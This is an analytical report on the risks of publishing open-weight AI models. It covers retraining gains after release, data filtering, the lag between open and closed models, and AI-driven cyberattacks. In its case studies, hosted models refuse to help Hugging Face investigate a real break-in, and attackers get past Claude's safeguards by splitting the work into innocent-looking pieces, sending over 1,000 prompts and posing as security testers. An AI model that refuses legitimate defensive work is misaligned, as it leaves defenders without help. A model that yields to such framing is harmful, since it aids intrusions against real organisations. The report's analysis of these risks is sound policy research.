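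Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the next version, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, beating two leading American models. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk. Open models were still much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing, while the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

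Developers still use the marginal argument. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated a model's cyber risk as limited, which requires that the model not materially expand the threat beyond "comparable open-weight models". This model may well meet that standard, but the same reasoning would now permit far more capable releases than it did in 2025. OpenAI's researchers had warned about this gradual drift.

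### New abilities from old weights

The gpt-oss test measured what OpenAI could get out of the weights around the time of release. An experiment from January 2025 showed how much people can add to a model after it is public. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. They also made the model keep thinking when it would have stopped early, so that it would check its work.

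| Test | Original model | After retraining | With longer thinking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, competition problems of varying difficulty | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The score on the AIME, which has only 30 problems, rose from 8 correct answers to 17, or 56.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored lower on the AIME, with 44.6%, but much higher on the science questions, with 73.3%.

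The original model still did worse when it was allowed up to 64 attempts at each problem and its most common answer was used. A tester who relied on that method would have underestimated what the weights could do.

The small number of examples suggests that the model already had most of the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, concludes that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights". However, good examples were scarce. The team began with 59,029 questions and had a stronger hosted model, Google's Gemini, write the solutions. When the team chose 1,000 examples carelessly, for example at random, the AIME score was about 30 points lower on average. Training on all 59,029 was hardly better than training on the best 1,000.

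These gains ranged from 9 to 30 points. They can't be compared directly with the 10 points assumed in the invented safety-margin calculation, because the scales differ. But a developer who had measured only the improvement on MATH500 would have badly underestimated the improvement on the AIME.

Smaller gains don't require any training. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a short instruction on formatting answers, recommended by Z.ai, raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. The UK institute thought its tests might slightly underestimate open models because it had not tuned its setup for them.

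In the s1 experiment, a small amount of training in reasoning at length improved Qwen2.5 greatly because the model had received little of it before. OpenAI's hacking test produced smaller gains because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a great deal of such training. Large gains are most likely when someone discovers a kind of training that the original developer didn't use. Developers now train most leading models to reason before releasing them, so the s1 method is unlikely to add another thirty points.

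The gpt-oss result does not prove that training for hacking is useless. Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Practice may have worked better for GLM-5.3 because it was already good at long tasks. If so, an owner who trains today's open-weight models this way could improve their hacking ability more than OpenAI improved that of gpt-oss.

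### Leaving knowledge out

If owners can undo refusals, a developer might instead publish a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. This is the main alternative to withholding, because it would let everyone else keep the benefits of open weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

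The filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a second program, trained on examples labelled by experts, to keep flagged but harmless documents in the final stage of training. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

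The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, but about as well on general knowledge, common sense and reading. When the biological threat questions came without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models also resisted retraining far better than models with other safeguards. Owners can undo most earlier protections within a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the missing subject. Retraining on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a method meant to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

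O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large attack. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend at least 10,000 times as much. Good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since experts spent more than $200,000 creating the harmless dataset and exam used in these tests. A real weapons dataset might be harder to assemble, but a state programme could presumably do it.

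A simpler attack is to put a passage containing the answer in the model's prompt, which requires no training. The filtered models could use such a passage. Adding the rival method made them bad at this too, but no defence withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. The owner still has to find the passage, and could then read it without the model's help. The danger is greater if a capable model can search thousands of papers and combine their contents, which these small models couldn't do.

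### When filtering fails

Data filtering has worked much less well for Evo 2, a biological model that learns from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that a version with 7 billion weights regained the target ability after 50 steps of retraining, which took less than an hour on one chip. Some of the knowledge seemed to have been in the model even before retraining.

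The most likely reason is that viruses resemble one another, so Evo 2 could quickly extend what it learned from related viruses to the ones missing from its training data. A written fact about a laboratory technique is harder to reconstruct from related text. Filtering therefore seems to work best when the dangerous knowledge is specific, appears in relatively few documents and can't be inferred from the remaining data.

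Filtering also has to remove almost all of the hazardous text to work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biological sources. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been halved. Once neither model refused requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* draws the partly reassuring conclusion that, if halving the data made no difference, an attacker may not gain much by putting it back.

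Filtering training data is a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack. To break into a program, a model has to understand code, notice mistakes and keep working through a long task. It learns these skills from ordinary programming, which is among the things customers most want from it. The weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests were general, and fixing them would also make the model better at legitimate work. A developer could remove attack manuals from the training data, but a model that programs well can work out much of what they contain.

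Filtering is also a poor way to make a model refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently better at resisting retraining than models trained on unfiltered data. Being rude or attempting a harmful request doesn't require the precise knowledge that helping with virology does.

Filtering would deprive some legitimate users of useful knowledge. The tests of general ability included high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the filtered material. The finding that filtering does no harm therefore doesn't apply to the researchers most likely to notice the missing knowledge. The provider of a hosted model could give these researchers access to a separate database, whereas anyone can supply the missing documents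 to an open-weight model.

It is also uncertain how well filtering works at scale, because the models in the experiments were much weaker than the leading models of the time. A larger model might infer more from the documents that remain, or it might have so much else to learn from that the missing documents matter less. Filtering could still lower the danger enough to justify releasing a somewhat more capable model, especially where biology is the main concern. Where hacking is the main concern, filtering does much less to raise the capability level at which releases should stop.

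### What a better-equipped owner could do

Every test of this kind gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's failure to draw out dangerous abilities is more informative than most because its team was among the best equipped in the world, but the team used simple tools and 2025 methods.

Later owners of the weights will also be able to train them on examples from stronger models. OpenAI used o3 to write some of the biology training material for gpt-oss, and the s1 team used Gemini to write training examples for its own model. Someone who retrains the same weights today can get examples from much stronger models, including open-weight ones that won't refuse to write them. An old model may therefore become more useful to an attacker as other models improve, even if nobody invents a new training method. This effect is limited, because at some point it is easier to use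 the stronger model directly.

An attack that needs 367 attempts becomes more practical as the computing cost of each attempt falls, although many failed attempts on a live network will still attract attention.

Many tests don't measure what someone who has the weights can already do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its built-in refusals, and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Zhang says developers often describe their misuse tests too vaguely for outsiders to check them or compare results. Withholding details can keep dangerous information from attackers, but it also makes it hard to judge how large any safety margin is.

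The tests can also overstate the danger. Most measure how well a model answers questions, and RAND's Guerra points out that getting information is one small step towards a biological attack. An attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't come closer to measuring real help, but they are slower and more expensive than automated tests and rarely cover all of these steps.

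A developer could measure part of what its tests miss by retesting its old models. If OpenAI repeated the gpt-oss test every year with its newest methods and teachers, the rise in scores would show how much ability the first test had missed. The results would come too late to affect the release of gpt-oss, but OpenAI could use them to replace one of the guesses in the next model's safety margin.

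## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Besides retesting its own old models, an open-weight developer can watch what closed models become able to do. The further open models trail the best closed ones, the more warning this gives.

### Computing a lag

An open model's lag on a test is the time from the date a closed model first scored at least as high to the open model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this definition to the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many difficult tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Z.ai released it in mid-June 2026. The first closed model to score at least 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

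The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The gap was nine points and 3.4 months, and these two measures can change at different rates. If closed models start improving twice as fast and the lag in months stays constant, the gap in points doubles, but the time to prepare stays the same.

On the same index, the shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. These figures cover only the 23 of 324 open models that beat every open model before them.

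These lags apply on the day of release. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. There have been 23 record-setting releases since 2023, or roughly one every two months, so the average lag over all days would be about a month longer than the average over release days.

### What the measurements found

In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch's headline gave the lag as three months. The estimate compares when closed and open models reached each level on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests into one score. Epoch ignored differences that weren't statistically significant. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2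 scored 125 and GPT-4 126.

The gap has varied widely around its average. For a few weeks in 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was about level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026, Epoch AI used a slightly different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

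The average gap in ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. According to Epoch AI, the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes about seven months, so the headline figure of four months is near the low end of what Epoch's own data support. The change from three months to four does not show that open models are falling further behind, because four is well inside the earlier estimate's interval and the method changed.

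Lags in computer-attack skills matter more for deciding when to stop releasing models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured them in two ways in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited people with technical training but little security knowledge, and the eight hardest needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

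On AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model can stall either by lacking hacking skill or by losing track of a long task. Combining the two methods gives a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

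*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a version of Epoch's index that covers only computer security. CAISI had estimated a lag of around four months for the same model, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

| Source | Skills | Period or model | Lag |
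|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer attack | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Computer attack | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer attack | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

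### Why the estimates differ

A single model, such as GLM-5.2, can have a different lag on each index, because it is better at some skills than others and the indexes weight those skills differently.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
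| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag varies even more from test to test. It was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index and five months behind on AISI's short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out. GLM-5.3 had no lag on the flaw-finding test that Axios reported.

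The choice of index also affects the measured lag of older models. DeepSeek V3's lag of 9.8 months comes from an index built around today's hardest tests. Models from 2023 and 2024 all score low on those tests, and their order is unreliable. In the scores that Epoch published in October 2025, DeepSeek V3 was ahead of every closed model released before o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. That would make its lag about three and a half months.

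Estimates of the gap disagree partly because some rely on tests whose questions are public. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 comparisons, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The longer estimate may be more accurate for attackers looking for undiscovered flaws, since those problems haven't been published either.

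The private figure could also be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside companies, which sometimes run them badly and so lower their scores. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests, which may have let their models reach high scores sooner. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months even on a test that few developers are likely to have trained for, in which models judge from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture.

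Analyses also disagree about the trend. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since, while yaroslavvb found that it peaked in December 2024 and has shrunk since. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its first reasoning model, R1, the following month. R1 was only 4.3 months behind o1-preview on several tests, so the lag tends to appear to shrink when measured from V3 and to grow when measured from R1.

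These figures all leave out closed models that companies haven't released. Epoch can score a model only if it has enough public test results, and leading laboratories sometimes keep their best models to themselves for safety or commercial reasons. Open models therefore trail the best existing models by more than the published lags. The extra lag doesn't give outsiders more warning, because they can't react to a model they don't know about.

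### What a lag can buy

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their providers can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible, researchers can see what kinds of harm people attempt, and defenders can repair software. Open-weight developers and governments can use evidence from real models instead of forecasts to decide where releases should stop.

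A lag of a few months leaves little time to fix flaws. In early November 2026, two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported from its work with Claude Mythos Preview.

Repairs can also help attackers until users receive them. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the updated browser, so anyone can study a fix and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Once open models can do this, defenders have to deliver repairs quickly as well as write them.

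A lag delays open models but doesn't limit what they will eventually be able to do. If closed models reach the dangerous level in January and the lag stays at six months, open models reach it in July. The delay is valuable if people use it to raise that level, for example by repairing software faster than new models find flaws. Six months makes much less difference in biology, where a defence may take years.

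The lag may also depend on how much closed developers release. Open-weight developers learn from the published results of closed models, and some train on those models' outputs. A closed developer that released less might therefore slow open-weight developers down, but it would also give everyone else less warning of new capabilities.

### Comparing the lag with the safety margin

In the earlier invented example, where models improved by 2 points a month, the developer had to stop at a measured score of 81.8, about nine months before reaching the dangerous level of 100. Suppose the developer instead stops only once a closed model has publicly reached 100. If its own best model is four months behind, or 8 points, that model then scores 92.

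| Lag | Best open model's score when a closed model reaches 100 | Time since open models passed 81.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 92 | 5.1 months |
| 6 months | 88 | 3.1 months |
| 7 months | 86 | 2.1 months |
| 10 months | 80 | Still 0.9 months to go |

If the lag is four to seven months, the developer is already two to five months past its stopping point when the warning comes. By then it has published models that have more than the accepted 5% chance of ending up above the dangerous level, given testing errors and later improvements. The decision would still look prudent, because no open model has measured 100 yet.

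The developer could still use the lag by reacting sooner. If it is seven months behind, it should stop releasing fully obedient models when closed models reach 95.8. If it is four months behind, it should stop at 89.8. If it also needs two months to confirm the result and change its plans, these thresholds fall to 91.8 and 85.8. A developer that doesn't know whether its lag is four months or seven should plan for four, because a shorter lag leaves less time to react.

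Several changes to the assumptions would make it safe to wait until closed models reach 100:

- A longer lag. Waiting works if the lag is more than 9.1 months, which is near the top of the range for private tests. The example also concerns the leading open-weight developer. One whose models are three months behind the best open ones has a total lag of seven to ten months, so it might have enough time.
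- Less improvement after release. If old weights never gained any ability, the margin would shrink to 4.1 months. A lag of seven months would then leave nearly three months to spare, and a lag of four would almost be enough.
- Better tests. Perfect measurement would reduce the margin to 5.0 months, so a lag of six would be enough even with the expected later gains.
- Faster progress. If both closed and open models improved by 4 points a month and the lag stayed the same in months, the margin would last only about four and a half months. At 1 point a month it would last 18 months, and waiting would be much too late.
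- Better defences. Defenders would have to raise the dangerous level by about 4 points if the lag is seven months, or by about 10 if it is four, before later improvements made the published models dangerous.
- Earlier disclosure. Closed laboratories could announce that an unreleased model had reached 100 two to five months before anyone outside could use it.

Other changes make waiting worse. When the later gain was itself uncertain, the margin in the example grew to 14.2 months, which would leave the developer seven to ten months late. The faster-progress case is also less comforting than it looks, because institutions, such as a government that needs six months to act, don't speed up along with the models.

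Unlike the lags, the safety margin isn't based on measurements. Nobody has established how many points old weights will gain, or where on any index the dangerous level lies. The comparison shows only that a lag of a few months can't replace a longer safety margin.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find flaws in software and build complete working attacks by itself. The model is a test of whether past lags can predict future ones. If AISI's figure for 2025, six to ten months, still held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. By July, AISI had cut its estimate to four to seven months, but it warned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

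Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

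GLM-5.3 also did well on problems without a known answer. Working with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page.

Open models improved abruptly. GLM-5.2, released in June, failed all 100 tasks in another Anthropic test, which required taking control of a running program, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of them. Kimi K3 had never managed the most serious kind of attack either. Someone who watched only open models would have seen a success rate of about zero in July and 12% a few weeks later. Results from closed models provided more notice, which is a point in favour of using the lag as a warning.

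Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, and it also restricted Mythos Preview because it predicted that such models would soon spread. Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.3's strength. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for computer security so far and estimated a four-month lag, which would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with the closed models of spring 2026.

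GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview at everything an attacker does. If we count Barry's six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release, we reach early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Building an attack on one program is also only part of breaking into an organisation. Reuters reported that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar set.

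The forecast was fairly accurate for the skill that had worried Anthropic most. Epoch's measured lag of about four months for general ability was closer to the actual lag than the figure AISI had measured for hacking in 2025. Defenders who had planned on at least six months would have had at least a month less than they expected. One case doesn't show that the next jump will spread as quickly, and a measured lag can only include gaps that open models have already closed. Open models may take much longer to complete long attacks as reliably as the best closed models, and that gap won't appear in the averages until they do.

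### Who can run the weights

The cost of hardware also limits who can use a published model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day, at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. A state could afford this indefinitely and a criminal group with a profitable target could afford it for a while, but a disturbed individual probably couldn't.

Most open models need less hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes, the combined memory of four Nvidia H100 chips. The model also needs some working space, so a single server with eight such chips would be a reasonable minimum, at about $24 an hour on the same assumption. Owners can get by with less hardware if they compress the weights or accept slower answers, which presumably applies to Kimi K3 too.

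Many users don't need their own chips, because companies host open models and charge by the amount of text processed. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus. Hosting companies can monitor their customers, at least in principle, so the hardware limit matters most to people who want to use a powerful model without being monitored. These include careful attackers, hospitals with confidential records, and investigators who don't want to send evidence to another company.

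The limit is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. If open models in general take about four months, people with an ordinary gaming computer are at most eight months behind those with a server. If that pattern holds, a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would run on such a computer by about April 2027. The pattern comes from general tests, and small models may do worse at long attacks, so the date could be later.

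Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is already useful to someone attacking software. Kumari reports that, given public information about two flaws, one recently found in Chrome, the model combined them into a working attack in eight hours. This took only 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 of computing.

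## What has happened with models already released

The attack that GLM-5.3-Flash built for $20.40 was an experiment. By December 2026, investigators had also seen attackers use published models against real organisations, while defenders and ordinary businesses relied on such models. A few developers had tried to withdraw something they had released, with little success.

### Trying to take a release back

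After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its host eventually took it down, but copies were still circulating widely in December 2025, as Transformer noted.

The best-known case with a language model is the leak of Meta's first Llama model in early 2023. Meta had offered the model only to researchers who applied for access, but within about a week somebody shared the weights through BitTorrent. Meta's takedown requests to websites could remove convenient links, but not the copies on other people's computers. Meta published the next version openly that July.

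A more recent case has clearer dates, though it involves attack software rather than weights. ARTEX is a free program that lets a language model plan and run a computer attack. Its developer withdrew the code because people were misusing it, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The code disappeared from its official page on 8 October 2026, and one of the largest known ARTEX campaigns began nine days later. By early November, researchers could find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to an FBI alert described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

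Weights are harder to share than code, so removing a 320-gigabyte model such as GLM-5.3 from the main repositories would probably deter more people than removing code would. Reputable hosting companies might also stop offering it.

Customers can lose access to a hosted model. US export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026.

### DeepSeek in a spying campaign

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the ARTEX campaign that began on 17 October. Vapor Panda is the security company's name for a group of spies linked to China. In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. It ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

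CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, but this figure includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). All of this is CrowdStrike's own account, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the company cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

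The model's main contribution was speed. A hacker typing by hand can run at most about 40 commands an hour, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A person chose the targets and goals, and the model decided which commands to run on the victim's network. One AI agent divided the work among others, which kept shared notes and tried a different approach if the first failed.

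Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reported that the techniques were familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, containing keys that the victim had probably never changed. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's email. In one mailbox it found settings for the body's private network, which it then entered with another key from the operator. Experienced spies had supplied the stolen material that the agent used.

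Attackers with fewer resources have used ARTEX too. The FBI warned that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Someone used it to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and CrowdStrike thinks this was probably one individual in China. The theft was a serious crime, but far from the mass harm that defines the dangerous level.

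### Whether a hosted model would have served as well

It isn't clear whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for access to a hosted copy. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another Chinese-speaking hacker who connected directly to DeepSeek's hosted service. Other attackers have used Claude, including in a September 2025 spying campaign (Knutsson, *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*) and a theft from the Mexican government (Los Angeles Times, *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers*, 2026).

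| Attack | Main model | Known results | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, September 2025 | Claude, hosted | About 30 targets, a few breached | Anthropic noticed unusual activity |
| Mexican government | Claude, hosted | 195 million identities stolen | A security firm discovered the breach |
| Unit 42's hacker | DeepSeek, hosted | AI's own attempts failed; manual attacks succeeded | The AI agent exposed the hacker's files |
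| Vapor Panda | Mostly DeepSeek, access unclear | More than 200 targets, about 140 probably breached | The attackers' server exposed their records |

Hosted models can do this kind of work. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work after the attackers split it into innocent-looking pieces and claimed to be testing security. ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

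But hackers have more trouble using a hosted model with strict safeguards. Claude at first refused to help the hackers in Mexico, who sent more than 1,000 prompts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic later banned their accounts. OpenAI's models refused requests from the hacker Unit 42 reported on, and OpenAI then disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to bypass, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. The FBI found that ARTEX users preferred DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no obvious safeguards when users described an attack as a security test.

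Price matters because AI agents read so much text. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost about $200 at the $0.14 per million that DeepSeek charges for V4 Flash, and $7,000 at the $5 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-5.5. These figures leave out the text the models wrote and any discounts, and Vapor Panda may have used a different DeepSeek model. A spy agency could afford either price for one target, but 200 similar intrusions would cost about $40,000 at DeepSeek's price and $1.4 million at OpenAI's.

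Vapor Panda could probably have run much the same campaign if DeepSeek had kept its weights private and offered the same cheap, permissive service. Publishing the weights makes more difference after DeepSeek bans a group, because the group could then run a downloaded copy or rent one from another company. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings.

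Banning hosted accounts also has limits. Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal other people's credentials for AI services, then using those services to search for more credentials. When a provider cancels a stolen account, the real owner loses access and the thief moves on to another stolen account.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a break-in during internal cybersecurity work at OpenAI. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, full of real attack commands, but hosted models refused to help it investigate. According to CBS News, those models included Claude Opus and Fable.

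The investigators switched to running GLM-5.2 on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

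This is good evidence that an open-weight model can help defenders when hosted ones won't. It fits the formal claim in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding can delay defenders more than attackers, but it can't show how often that happens. Nobody repeated the analysis with a different model or by hand, so the time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate. The company also makes its money from open models, and has more hardware and expertise than most attack victims.

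Hugging Face might have been able to use a hosted model if it had arranged access in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic give approved security teams access to their models for this kind of work, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Approval could prevent some refusals, but the investigators would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face recommends having a model tested and ready before an attack, and doesn't regard its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

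Nobody found out how good the model had to be, either. GLM-5.2 was about a month old and among the best open models available. A reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would have been enough for a company with less hardware. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines, but nobody reported trying the smaller model on the same log.

Stopping early wouldn't necessarily have deprived Hugging Face of this help. The investigators used GLM-5.2, which was far worse than GLM-5.3 at building complete attacks. A developer could have released GLM-5.2 and stopped before GLM-5.3, though a wider safety margin might have ruled out GLM-5.2 as well.

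### Cheaper AI

The best-documented benefit of open models is their low price. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Chinese models handled 30% to 46% of its business traffic each week from February to early July 2026, up from 4.5% a year earlier, according to AI Central's *The Undercut*. OpenRouter says Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs 1,200 AI agents on Chinese models and has halved its spending on AI.

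The savings are modest for a smaller business. CNA's *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* estimates that a sales team of 50 might use 450 million tokens a month. This would cost about $3,150 with GPT-5.5, roughly two to three times as much as with a Chinese model, so switching would save between $1,600 and $2,100 a month.

Not all of this saving comes from publishing weights. Experts told CNA that Chinese models are cheap because of efficient designs, lower energy and data centre costs, government subsidies and aggressive pricing. A Chinese company could offer a cheap model without letting anyone download it. Published weights let several hosts sell the same model, which should lower its price further, but these figures don't separate that effect from the others. OpenRouter's customers want to choose between models, so they may be more sensitive to price than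 businesses in general.

Most of the savings don't require a near-frontier model. Companies increasingly keep the best models for difficult work and send routine tasks to cheaper ones, as ASPI's *Winning the AI race, losing the AI market* (2026) describes. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, predicts that within 12 to 18 months 80% of AI work will run on models that cost 99% less than the leading ones. Developers can't recall the cheap models already public, so businesses could keep using them for customer chats and document summaries even if developers stopped releasing stronger ones.

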